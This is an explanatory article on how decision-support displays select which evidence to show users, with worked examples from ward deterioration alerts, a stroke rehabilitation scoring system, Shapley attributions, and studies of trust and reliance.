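# Selective presentation of evidence in AI decision-support interfaces

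## What selective presentation is

Selective presentation of evidence means showing the user of a decision-support system only a chosen part of the information relevant to a case. A decision-support system is software that informs a person's decision. For instance, a program may estimate the risk that a hospital patient will get worse, while a nurse or doctor decides what to do. Researchers have tested such systems in areas including pretrial detention, lending, fraud detection and sepsis treatment. A case record usually holds more than a screen can show or a busy person can read, so a designer has to decide which items appear, what to show beside them for comparison, and what users must click to see.

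A hospital ward might use a model that reads forty values from a patient's record, mostly vital signs and laboratory results, and alerts staff when it computes a high risk score. For one patient, the alert shows three of the forty values, each beside its normal range: a respiratory rate of 26 breaths a minute (12 to 20), a heart rate of 112 beats a minute (60 to 100) and an oxygen saturation of 90% (95% to 100%). All three figures are correct, but the patient has chronic lung disease and her saturation is usually 90%. The alert omits her diagnosis and last month's readings, which are elsewhere in the record. A nurse who sees only the alert has no sign that anything is missing, and could mistake the patient's usual saturation for a reason to worry.

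The patient is invented, but clinicians describe the same problem. For *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two hospitals in Brisbane. Both hospitals use a warning score that turns one set of vital signs into a number from 0 to 8 or more. The clinicians complained that the display left out current conditions, prescribed drugs and earlier observations, which they needed to tell a new change from a patient's usual state. A junior doctor gave the example of a patient with no symptoms whose systolic blood pressure is normally 95. When it drops to 89, just under the alert threshold of 90, a nurse has to notify the doctor in the middle of the night. Fifteen interviews cannot show how often this happens. The score is simple and uses no machine learning, but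 a more complex model with the same display would omit the same information.

### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence item | One thing the display can show: a value from the current case, a past case, or a passage from a document | The respiratory rate of 26 |
| Feature | One input variable of a model | Respiratory rate, whatever its value in this patient |
| Feature attribution | A number for how far a feature moved the model's output away from its output at the baseline | Respiratory rate added 12 points to the risk score |
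| Baseline | The reference for comparing a value or a prediction | The range 12 to 20, or the patient's own rate last week |
| Faithfulness | How accurately an explanation reports what drove the model's output | Low, if the alert names respiratory rate when heart rate drove the score |
| Trust | The user's attitude towards the system | The nurse considers the alerts dependable |
| Reliance | How far a person's decision follows the system's advice | The nurse calls a doctor because of the alert |
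| Over-reliance | Following advice that is wrong | She calls the emergency team to a patient who is in her usual state |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting advice that is right | She dismisses the alert for a patient who is getting worse |

Trust and reliance do not always occur together. The Brisbane hospitals require nurses to escalate when a score crosses a threshold, so a nurse there may follow an alert that she does not believe.

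An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports how the model reached its prediction, even when that prediction is wrong about the patient. A correct prediction can also come with a poor explanation. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a study of clinicians' views, deliberately used scenarios that paired accurate predictions of deterioration with explanations of varying correctness, partly to check that clinicians would not reject a good prediction because of a flawed explanation.

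Attributions, which designers often compute as Shapley values (averages of a feature's effect over all orders of adding features), can describe one patient or a whole population. A feature that ranks high across a population can have no bearing on a particular patient. Clinicians at the bedside want explanations specific to the patient they are treating. In interviews for *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a physician asked to see whatever was "making the score change" for the patient at hand. But according to *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for sepsis in intensive care, 64 studies reported some form of explanation, and most of these explanations described the model's behaviour in general.

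### Three meanings of "influential data point"

In selective presentation, "evidence" can mean a value in the current case, a record in the training data, or a passage from a document. A designer who confuses these will show the wrong kind of evidence.

A value is influential if changing it would change the model's output for this patient. Anyone with access to the model can test this by replacing the respiratory rate of 26 with 16 and running the model again.

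Training records influence the model, and through it the predictions for every later patient. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) define influential instances as the training samples with the highest impact on the model's state. They distinguish these from similar examples, the samples closest to the case in question. The most similar samples need not be the most influential. If the training data held hundreds of patients much like the current one, removing any one of them would hardly change the model, while removing one odd record from a sparse region might change it noticeably.

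When an interface shows a retrieved passage, such as a sentence from a treatment guideline, the user mostly needs to know whether the passage supports the answer, which is a separate question from whether it influenced the model. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) compares two kinds of highlighted text that look alike on a screen. The first kind marks the words that weighed most in a program's judgment of whether a review is positive. These highlights describe the program's process, and the reader still has to judge the review. The second kind marks the sentence in a trusted source that contains the answer to a factual question, so the reader can check the program's answer against that sentence alone.

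### Omitting, comparing and altering

A display can mislead about the patient with lung disease in several ways that need different fixes. The alert omits her diagnosis, for example, and a link to the full record would help if the nurse has a reason to open it.

Choosing a baseline is different from omission, because it can change how a value looks without removing evidence or changing the value. The alert compares an oxygen saturation of 90% with the range for healthy people, which makes it look alarming, but it looks ordinary compared with the patient's own readings from last month. To guard against this, the display has to state whose range it is using or show more than one.

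Alteration changes the item itself. Software might fill in a missing temperature with the ward average, smooth out a brief drop in blood pressure, or paraphrase a guideline so that "may be considered" becomes "is recommended". Omission and a change of baseline can mislead even when every figure on the screen is true, whereas alteration displays something that is not in the record. Users can detect it only by comparing the display with the original.

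Some explanations openly alter input values. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, for example that a respiratory rate of 18 would have kept the score below the alert threshold. The patient never had that rate, but showing it does no harm as long as the display marks it as hypothetical. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes this from contrastive explanation, which explains the difference between two outcomes, such as why the system proposes treatment P rather than treatment Q. The two types are harder to tell apart when the only possible outputs are alert and no alert.

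### Why designers select

The most obvious reason to present evidence selectively is that users have limited time. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes an American academic hospital where each physician team looks after 12 patients on average and 20 at most. The physicians spend most of the day on rounds across many units and read the record on mobile devices. The hospital's deterioration model recomputes every patient's score every 15 minutes from 31 physiological measures. Someone who wanted to see the inputs behind each score would have to read 96 sets of 31 numbers per patient per day, or close to 3,000 numbers, many of them repeats.

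In design sessions, the clinicians generally preferred to hear only about patients at high risk. The designers also decided to hide the score, because the model separated patients only moderately well (an area under the curve of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and they did not want users to read a higher number within the flagged group as a higher risk. Withholding the score was more honest than showing it. Clinicians instead see a flag when the score passes 65 out of 100, with a statement that such patients have a 1 in 5 chance of needing a rapid response team or intensive care within the next 6 to 18 hours. However, sensitivity at that threshold was also 0.20, so roughly four in five of the patients who deteriorated in that window would not have been flagged, and the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a patient is well.

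Staff attention is also limited. The larger of the two Brisbane hospitals generated about 150,000 deterioration alerts in 2019, or about 410 a day. A systematic review, *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems*, quotes a report from another site where nurses ignored most of the alerts. This caused the software to send repeat alerts for the same patients, which tired the nurses further.

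The length of the record makes both problems worse, because the missing context is often in it but nobody has time to look. The doctors Blythe and colleagues interviewed wanted one screen showing vital-sign trends, medications and the effect of each variable on the score. They were asking for a better selection rather than the whole record.

### How people select when they explain

People also leave out most of what they could say when they explain things to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy and the social sciences. Two of his main findings apply directly to displays: explanations are contrastive, and people select them "in a biased manner".

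Contrastive means that someone who asks why P happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than some alternative Q, which Miller calls the foil. He imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. If a user asks why a picture counts as a fly rather than a beetle, the program should cite the five eyes, because beetles in its simple table have two. Citing the six legs would not help, because beetles also have six, but the legs become relevant if the foil is a spider. Hilton (1991) asks why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan in 1945 rather than on North Korea in 1951. One answer is that in 1945 it did not have to fear nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies. A different foil would call for a different answer about the same event.

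A contrast also makes explaining easier because, as *Explainable AI* (2017) reports from the philosopher Lipton, the explainer needs to know only the difference between the two cases, not every cause. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive and thinks that traditional theories can deal with those that are. This dispute matters little for display design, because a normal range printed beside a value supplies a foil whether or not the user had one in mind. Miller recommends the normal case as the default when nobody has named a foil. In his example, a system could explain a glaucoma diagnosis by comparison with typical people who do not have the disease.

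People have to select among causes because there are so many. Miller cites a story of a fatal car accident, only a few paragraphs long, that contains over 20 events and 30 causes. Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, proposed that people pick out abnormal conditions as causes. Asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded, people prefer "faulty seals" to "oxygen in the atmosphere" because oxygen is present at every launch. The dominant theory at the time held that people find causes by looking for what varies with the effect. They consider whether other people act the same way, whether the person acts that way in other situations, and whether it happens repeatedly. Hilton and Slugoski argued that this information matters because it supplies contrast cases. Their first experiment showed that background knowledge changed how informative people found it, and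 their second showed that these differences predicted which causes people chose.

How improbable an event is only partly determines whether people see it as abnormal. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky that Miller retells, participants read about an accident and completed a sentence beginning "if only". In one version the victim had taken an unusual route home, and in another he had left early. Participants tended to undo whichever of these their version included, and did not just pick the least likely event in the story. A program that ranks a patient's values by their distance from the population average therefore captures only part of what a person would single out.

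Listeners expect a speaker to say only what is relevant. Tetlock and Boettger, whose work Miller also describes, asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Predictions became less extreme when the experimenters added irrelevant facts about the student. In a later study, this effect disappeared when participants learned that the facts had been drawn at random. This is a good argument for leaving out irrelevant facts, since they weaken the effect of the evidence that matters. But if readers take an item's presence as a sign that it is relevant, they may also take its absence as a sign that it is irrelevant, which should worry designers. These experiments did not test that second inference.

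One result in Miller's review counts against short explanations. Kulesza and colleagues gave users of a song recommender explanations that varied in soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they covered all the underlying causes). Users liked sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for clarification more often when given them. A list of three true values is sound but incomplete. But people have more time to read when choosing a song than during a ward round, and Kulesza and colleagues added "don't overwhelm" to their advice to be sound and complete.

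### Evidence that explains an alert and evidence that tests it

People explain selectively to make themselves understood. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that human explainers rarely aim to help listeners find the explainer's flaws, whereas a decision-support system should help its user notice when it is wrong. They suggest that modelling explanations on human ones may conflict with that goal. The evidence that makes a conclusion easy to grasp may not be the evidence that would expose a mistake.

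Fok and Weld go further, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify the advice, and that its faithfulness to the model is largely irrelevant. In their example, a program labels a maze solvable and draws the path, so a person can check whether the path crosses a wall. Without the path, the person must solve the maze or trust the program. Most explanations in the experiments they review are lists of important features, which give a person nothing comparable to check.

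Fok and Weld's table of earlier experiments has 29 entries. In the five where the explanation let people verify the program's advice, people and program together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 showed such a gain, and in those three it came from the program's advice and confidence score, without any explanation. This pattern supports their theory but isn't an independent test of it, because they classified the explanations themselves after the results were published.

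Few explanations on a ward help people check an answer the way a path drawn through a maze does. Some of the clinicians in Brisbane feared that early hints about a diagnosis would hinder checking. A nurse educator had seen colleagues fixate on sepsis when the patient had an unrelated problem. An alert listing fever, fast pulse and fast breathing would fit sepsis and give nobody a reason to look further.

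For the patient with lung disease, the most useful item is the diagnosis that explains her low oxygen saturation. The model never used that diagnosis, so its attribution is zero. A display that ranks items by their effect on the score will leave the diagnosis out, even if it shows more rows.

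## A stroke rehabilitation system that shows three measures

A stroke often leaves one arm weaker than the other. Therapists ask the patient to make simple movements, such as raising a cup to the mouth, and judge how well the weak arm performs them. *Co-Design and Evaluation of an Intelligent Decision Support System for Stroke Rehabilitation* (Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that scores these movements from a camera recording and shows the therapist three of the measurements behind each score. The paper documents the design process from the first interviews to a test with therapists, so readers can see where each choice about the evidence came from.

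### What the therapists asked for

Lee and colleagues interviewed nine therapists from five rehabilitation centres. One said there is "no exact single definition of normality" for these movements. Therapists instead treat what the patient's unaffected arm can do as normal for that patient. This comparison holds age, build and old injuries roughly constant, which a norm taken from healthy people cannot do. It works less well if something else, such as arthritis, limits both arms, because the affected arm may then look less impaired than it is.

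The therapists did a full examination of each patient only every two or three months because it took so long. In the session the researchers observed, the therapist had to keep moving around the patient to see everything. When therapists were unsure, they filmed the movement and watched it several times, or asked a colleague. The therapists wanted a second opinion on the score, plus measurements such as how close the hand came to its target and how far the shoulder rose.

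None of the centres used any technology for this work. One had given up on a system that took too long to set up, and a therapist there asked for graphics that could be read quickly. Lee and colleagues concluded that a display of every measurement would overwhelm therapists. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the request for speed, and their later test did not include such a display.

### How the program chooses features

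Fifteen stroke patients and 11 healthy people performed three exercises in front of a Kinect, a depth camera that tracks the positions of the joints. The program turns each recording into features such as the largest elbow angle or the average speed of the wrist. A therapist scored the movements from 0 to 2 on range of motion, smoothness and compensation (using other parts of the body to get the hand to its target). Patients compensate in different ways. One raised his shoulder and rotated his trunk, while another raised his shoulder and leaned backward. Lee and colleagues therefore wanted the program to choose features for each movement instead of using one list for everybody.

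The program starts with no features. At each step it either looks up one more feature or stops and gives a score. Each feature adds a penalty of 0.01, a wrong score adds 1, and a right score adds nothing. A neural network learns from the labelled recordings, through reinforcement learning, which step has the lowest expected penalty. Stopping has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance that the program's current best guess is right. Looking up one more feature and then stopping has an expected penalty of 0.01 + (1 − *p*′), where *p*′ is the average chance of being right after the lookup. The lookup is therefore worthwhile only if *p*′ − *p* is more than 0.01, or one percentage point.

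Suppose the program is scoring compensation. It has looked up how far the shoulder rose, and it gives an 80% chance to a score of 2 (no compensation) and 20% to a score of 1 (one joint compensates). Stopping now has an expected loss of 0.20. The program could next look up how far the trunk leans to the side. In one movement out of ten the lean is large, and the chance that the right score is 1 rises to 80%. In the other nine the lean is small, and the chance of a 2 rises to about 87%. After looking, the program would be right 86% of the time, so its expected loss would be 0.14 for errors plus 0.01 for the lookup, or 0.15. Because this is less than 0.20, the program looks up the lean.

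The lean turns out to be small, and the expected penalty for stopping now is 0.13. Another feature might raise the chance of a 2 to 95% or lower it to 70%, but 2 would remain the best guess either way. Checking that feature would therefore add a penalty of 0.01 without making the program right more often on average. The program stops unless that feature would become useful together with a later one.

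A therapist might well want to see that last feature, because a 70% chance of a 2 could call for watching the video more closely than a 95% chance would. But the program's penalties depend only on the final score, so evidence that changes how certain an answer is, but not the answer itself, has no value in the selection.

The selection worked well for prediction. Lee and colleagues used F1 to measure how well the program matched the therapist's scores. F1 combines the share of the program's calls that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The program scored 0.81, compared with 0.69 for a method that uses one fixed list of features. A second therapist matched the first at 0.76. A follow-up paper, *A Human-AI Collaborative Approach for Clinical Decision Making on Rehabilitation Assessment* (Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues, 2021), compared the program with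 a network that used every feature. It reports a loss of 0.016 from selection, although the scores it gives imply 0.026. Either way, the program lost little accuracy by leaving out most of the features.

### What the therapist sees

The program may use more than three features, but the display shows only the three with the highest information gain, a measure of how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the score. It plots them on a radar chart, where each feature has its own axis running out from the centre. One outline shows the affected arm and another the unaffected arm.

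Other tabs show the paths of the shoulder, elbow and wrist for both arms, and the video frames in which the selected features occur, such as the moment when the elbow bends furthest. The full video remains available, and the display shows the program's accuracy beside its predicted score. Two therapists helped rename the features. For example, "normalized trajectory distance of spine x" became "leaning trunk to the side".

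The 2021 paper gives the values for one patient whose range of motion the program scored as incorrect:

| Feature (normalised) | Affected arm | Unaffected arm |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum target position | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Maximum elbow flexion | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Maximum elbow trajectory to head | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Only the target position differs much between the arms. This can happen because the program selects the features and predicts the score from the affected arm alone, after training on healthy volunteers and other patients. The comparison with the unaffected arm comes afterwards. It matches how therapists think, but a therapist would be wrong to take the gap between the two outlines as the reason for the program's score. The chart can also omit a feature on which the arms differ greatly, if the program did not use it to choose a score.

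### The test with seven therapists

Seven therapists from four centres tested the display. They had not labelled the data or reviewed the interface, but they had all taken part in the interviews about what therapists needed, which may have made them favour the display. Each assessed 45 videos of about a minute, using the video alone for 15, the video with the predicted score for 15, and the full display for 15. Lee and colleagues matched the groups of patients for ability and randomised the order of the interfaces.

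| Average result | Video only | Video and score | Full display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between therapists (F1) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Total time per assessment (seconds) | 79 | 98 | 98 |
| Time watching video (seconds) | 79 | 82 | 47 |
| Effort (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Intention to use (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.4 |

Agreement was significantly higher with the full display (0.7138) than with video alone (p < 0.01). That figure appears in the published paper and in the results section of the preprint, *Opportunities of a Machine Learning-based Decision Support System for Stroke Rehabilitation Assessment* (2020), but the preprint's abstract has 0.7108.

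More than half of the rise in therapists' agreement appeared when they saw only the predicted score, and the further gain from the full display was not significant (p = 0.19). Lee and colleagues credit the added analysis for the rise, partly because the full display differed from video alone at a stricter significance level than the score-only display did. But comparing those two p-values does not test whether the full display is better than the score alone. The study gives little evidence that the three measures, the frames and the joint paths made therapists agree more than the score alone would have.

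Six of the seven therapists preferred the display to video alone. The therapists also reported less effort with it, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level. The differences in trust were not significant.

Agreement is also a weak measure of quality, because seven therapists who all accept the same wrong score agree perfectly. The study did not compare their assessments with a correct answer, so the higher agreement could mean that the display helped them see the movement better or that it shifted their assessments towards the program's score.

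### Less time watching the video

Therapists spent less time on the video, down from 79 to 47 seconds per assessment, but their total time rose from 79 to 98 seconds because they also read the other tabs. Neither difference was significant in the published analysis, although the preprint had reported the fall in viewing time as significant.

Even if the fall is real, it could mean that therapists found the evidence faster or that they checked less. One therapist's comments support both readings. The therapist replayed videos less, relied more on the analysis, and spent less time checking range-of-motion predictions after finding that they usually matched the therapist's own judgment. Compensation predictions were less reliable, so the therapist checked those more closely and noticed that one patient leaned to the side, which the analysis did not measure. To notice the omission, the therapist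 had to know what leaning looks like and find it in the video.

### Letting therapists change the selection

Some therapists wanted to correct such omissions themselves, and the 2021 version lets them. Lee and colleagues first turned two therapists' knowledge into 15 if-then rules, each comparing a feature with a threshold. Five therapists then reviewed three patients each and could add a feature, remove one or change a threshold. They could also use the value from the unaffected arm as the threshold, so that the patient's own baseline is used in the calculation as well as displayed.

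To score a movement, the program divides each feature by its threshold, caps each result at 1 and averages them. It then combines this average with the neural network's prediction, giving more weight to whichever has been more accurate. For the patient in the table above, rules based on the unaffected arm would give 0.34 for target position, 1 for elbow flexion and 0.96 for elbow trajectory. The average is 0.77, which suggests a fairly good movement even though the target position is about a third of the unaffected arm's. If the therapist removed the two elbow rules, the average would fall to 0.34, so averaging in more true measurements can hide a problem.

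On average, the therapists added 7.3 features per patient and removed 0.3. This suggests that they found the original selection too narrow, but the interface also encouraged additions by showing how much a new feature would improve the program's performance. After the changes, the combined program's match with the first therapist's scores rose from 0.83 to 0.91. That figure is probably optimistic, because Lee and colleagues tested the program on the same 15 patients for whom the therapists had adjusted the rules. They also did not test whether therapists made better assessments with the program.

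### When the program is wrong

*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) compared people's assessments with a reference answer, again one therapist's scores. Seven therapists and ten people without training judged the cup exercise from video, then saw the program's output and could change their assessments. In one condition they saw the radar chart, with its three features now chosen by SHAP. In the other they also read counterfactual explanations, for example that the predicted score would change from full to limited range of motion if two of the patient's measurements fell to certain values.

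When the output was wrong, the radar chart made people agree with each other more and perform worse. After the therapists saw the output, their F1 against the reference fell by 8.6 points (on a scale of 100), while their agreement rose by 1.4. For the untrained participants, F1 fell by 18.0 points and agreement rose by 8.0. The change in the therapists' agreement is small, but the results show that agreement can rise while accuracy falls, so the 2020 result does not establish that the display improved assessment.

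Counterfactual explanations reduced the effect of wrong outputs. After a wrong output, the therapists' F1 fell by only 2.8 points and the untrained participants' by 14.0. Decisions took longer, with therapists taking 70 seconds instead of 49. Across both groups, average trust was 45 out of 100 with counterfactuals and 74 without them. The score of 45 was closer to the program's accuracy in the experiment, because Lee and Chew had chosen cases in which it was right only three times out of eight.

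This mix of cases also makes the counterfactuals look better than they might in a clinic. The therapists saw 35 wrong outputs and 21 right ones in each condition. With counterfactuals they accepted 11 fewer of the wrong outputs, but also 6 fewer of the right ones. Those are drops of 31 and 29 percentage points, so their scepticism increased about equally for wrong and right outputs. Their decisions improved overall because most of the outputs were wrong. With a program that is right nine times out of ten, the same drops would add many more rejections of right outputs than of wrong ones, though 6 decisions are too few to predict this with confidence. The untrained participants did become more discerning, accepting 28 fewer of 50 wrong outputs and only 4 fewer of 30 right ones.

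*Enhancing Clinician Decision-Making via Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Expert Fusion for Stroke Rehabilitation* (2026) continues the work on stroke assessment with other researchers. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), by another team, is more relevant to displays that leave features out. In its experiment, counterfactuals that gave a range of values increased reliance compared with no explanation, but only when participants could see all the features. When the experimenters hid key features, participants followed the program in most scenarios, at similar rates with or without an explanation.

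## Ranking the evidence and deciding how much to show

A display that shows a few items out of many needs a rule for ranking them and a rule for where to stop. The stroke program set a penalty for looking up each feature and stopped when the next one was no longer worth it. In most systems, by contrast, the model uses every feature, software then scores each value by its effect on the output, and the screen shows the values with the highest scores. Such a screen is a top-k display, where k is the number of items on it.

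### How software scores a value

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Suppose a risk score rises by 1.2 points for every extra breath a minute. For a patient who takes 26 breaths a minute, one possible attribution to breathing rate is 1.2 × 26 = 31.2 points. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that this implicitly compares the patient with someone whose value is zero, which makes little sense for breathing. A baseline of 16 gives 1.2 × (26 − 16) = 12 points. A different baseline would change the attribution and could change how the features rank.

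In a linear model, respiratory rate contributes the same amount whatever the heart rate is. In most other models the two can interact, so that fast breathing counts for more when the pulse is also fast. Here are the outputs of an invented model for one patient, with each value either at its baseline or at the patient's own level:

| Values taken from the patient | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
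| Respiratory rate only | 18 |
| Heart rate only | 14 |
| Both | 30 |

Respiratory rate adds 8 points if it goes in first (10 to 18) and 16 if it goes in after heart rate (14 to 30). There is no reason in the model to prefer either order, so the Shapley value is the average, 12. Heart rate adds 4 points if it goes in first and 12 if it goes in second, for an average of 8. Together they account for the 20 points between 10 and 30.

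The method comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among the people who produced it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company that knows what its profit would be with any group of employees at work. An employee's share is the average difference that he or she makes to all possible groups of colleagues. For feature *i* in a model with *d* features, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (*d* − |S| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S) ]

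The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *i*, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term *v*(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the patient's values and all others count as absent. The second bracket is the change in output from adding feature *i* to S. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. With two features, S is either empty or holds the other feature, and both weights are 1/2, which gives the averages above.

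A model still needs a value for an absent feature. The two-feature example used a fixed baseline, but software can also draw replacement values from other patients' records and average the outputs. Chen and colleagues explain that drawing only values that fit the patient's remaining ones spreads credit across correlated features, including some that the model does not use. In a top-k display, if systolic and mean blood pressure share the credit for one problem, both may fall below the cut-off even though their combined credit would have ranked first. A designer can prevent this by adding up the attributions of closely related features and showing them as one item.

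The number of sets of features doubles with every added feature. For a model with forty features, calculating each Shapley value exactly requires about 550 billion sets, so general-purpose software uses a sample of them. Faster methods exist for particular kinds of model, such as decision trees.

### What to rank by

Ranking by attribution size puts the values that most influence the model first. Lai and colleagues describe three other goals, taken from research on how people select what to include in an explanation.

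| Goal | What comes first | Who might want it | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Values that moved the output most | Someone checking what drove a prediction | Facts that matter to the case but not to the model |
| Relevance | Values the user considers important for the decision | A loan officer assessing an application | Poor reasons that the model used |
| Abnormality | Values or reasons that would surprise the user | An engineer looking for errors in the model | Ordinary values that settle the case |
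| Changeability | Values that someone can alter | A refused applicant who wants to apply again | Fixed facts that counted for more |

A list of reasons for a refused loan applicant should put credit inquiries above income, even if income had more influence, because he can make fewer inquiries more easily than he can raise his income by half. The loan officer who refused him needs a different list, and an engineer may want nearly the opposite of the officer's list because she is looking for inputs that should not have counted at all.

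For the patient with chronic lung disease, ranking by influence would put her fast breathing first, while ranking by changeability would put something like her oxygen flow first. Ranking by relevance to the nurse would put the diagnosis first, but the model does not use it, so someone would have to add it to the candidates beforehand.

Mixing goals in one list can also mislead readers, who will probably assume that the top item had the most influence. A list in any other order therefore needs a heading such as "Factors you can change".

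### What a top-three display can hide

Suppose a lender's model estimates an applicant's risk of default, and its output is 0.5 above its output at the baseline. Eight features account for the difference:

| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Missed payments | +0.9 |
| Size of the loan | +0.7 |
| Recent credit inquiries | +0.5 |
| Income | −0.4 |
| Years in current job | −0.4 |
| Savings | −0.3 |
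| Age of oldest account | −0.3 |
| Home ownership | −0.2 |
| **Net** | **+0.5** |

A display of the top three features shows missed payments, loan size and credit inquiries, which together add 2.1 to the model's risk estimate. It omits all five features that lower the estimate, by 1.6 in total. The loan officer sees nothing in the applicant's favour, although more features lower the estimate than raise it.

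Coverage, the share of the total absolute attribution that the displayed items account for, does not reveal this. The absolute contributions add up to 3.7, so the three displayed items cover 2.1/3.7, or 57%. The omitted items make up the other 43%, and all of them point in the opposite direction.

The size of the error depends on the scale. Many models add contributions on the log-odds scale, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. If the baseline risk is 20%, a net contribution of +0.5 raises it to 29%. An officer who assumed the three visible bars were the only contributions would estimate 67%.

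Adding rows helps only slowly. The fourth and fifth items bring the visible total down to +1.3 and coverage up to 78%. Reaching 80% coverage takes six items, which still add up to +1.0, twice the true net. Coverage measures the size of contributions but not their direction, so a display can meet a high coverage target and still give a lopsided picture.

A better display adds a bar for "all other factors, −1.6" below the top three. The four bars then add up to +0.5, and the officer can see that a good deal of evidence points to lower risk. A single bar works here because all the hidden factors lower the risk. If they contributed +0.8 and −0.8, the bar would read zero, as if nothing important were missing. Separate bars for "other factors that raise the risk" and "other factors that lower it" avoid that problem, though the officer would still have to open the full list to learn that income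 was among them. A designer could also reserve rows for each side, for example two for the strongest factors against the applicant and two for the strongest in his favour.

A fixed number of rows also gives different coverage from one case to the next. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), a study of the internal features of language models, found similar variation within a model, where the top 100 features captured 75% to 85% of the total attribution in most layers but only about 30% in the first. Coverage also varies between applicants, since one may owe his score to a single missed payment and another to a dozen small things. An average coverage figure would hide this variation, so the display should calculate the remainder for each case.

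### Two features or eight

There is little direct evidence on how many items people can use. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study of concept-based explanations by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who recommended at most 32 concepts per explanation. However, the largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16, and accuracy was highest with no more than 8.

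*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) varied the number of features a model used in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its prediction. Every participant saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, in the main comparisons, the same prediction, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the screen presented the model.

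In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the apartment's price. Those who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients guessed its predictions best. But they did not follow it more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without coefficients, even though participants in the first experiment reported somewhat more confidence in the two-feature model. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

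To test whether people would catch a mistake, the researchers used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the unusual combination, so its prediction was far too high.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Correcting the model on the odd apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse with visible coefficients |
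| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, close to the US median | Worse with visible coefficients |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated all prices before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Two-feature model only; half the participants saw a warning about odd apartments | Worse with visible coefficients, but no significant difference with the warning |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. Participants who could predict the model's high price may also have stuck to that number. But the fourth experiment removed the prediction step, and visible coefficients still made people worse at correcting the model, so sticking to their own prediction cannot be the whole explanation. The warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms moved participants' estimates further from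 the model's inflated prices.

These results give designers only limited support for choosing a short list. People could predict the model's output more easily when it used fewer features, but the number of features had no strong effect on whether they caught its mistakes. People shown the model with eight features and all their coefficients did worst at guessing its output, following it and estimating prices, though the researchers made that comparison only after seeing the results. All eight facts about the case stayed on the screen in every condition, so the experiments did not test the effect of hiding any of them.

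The effect of the warning is the more useful finding. The number of bedrooms was always on the screen, yet many participants seem to have overlooked what it implied until a one-sentence message pointed it out. The message selected evidence by abnormality. But the researchers knew which apartments were odd because they had made them up. They suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases. On a busy ward, that model would have to be right most of the time, or staff would ignore it as they do other alerts.

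### Filtering by what users consider relevant

Lai and colleagues tested selection by relevance with a program that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative. They trained it on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it classified 85% of new reviews correctly. For each prediction, the interface highlighted the ten words with the most weight, in blue for positive or red for negative. Some of these words, such as "this" and "to", have nothing to do with whether a review is positive.

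In one method for choosing which highlights to show, people first look at ten sample reviews and indicate which words matter for judging them. A simple statistical model learns from these answers to predict which words a person would consider relevant in a new review. The screen keeps the highlights on those words and greys out the others.

In the first experiment, 118 people judged 20 reviews with the program's help. One group saw the original highlights. A second group had first agreed or disagreed with each of the program's highlights in sample reviews, and a third had written down words they considered important. Both groups then saw highlights filtered by their answers. They found the program more useful than the first group did, but the whole task more demanding. Neither accuracy nor over-reliance differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.09 and p = 0.06).

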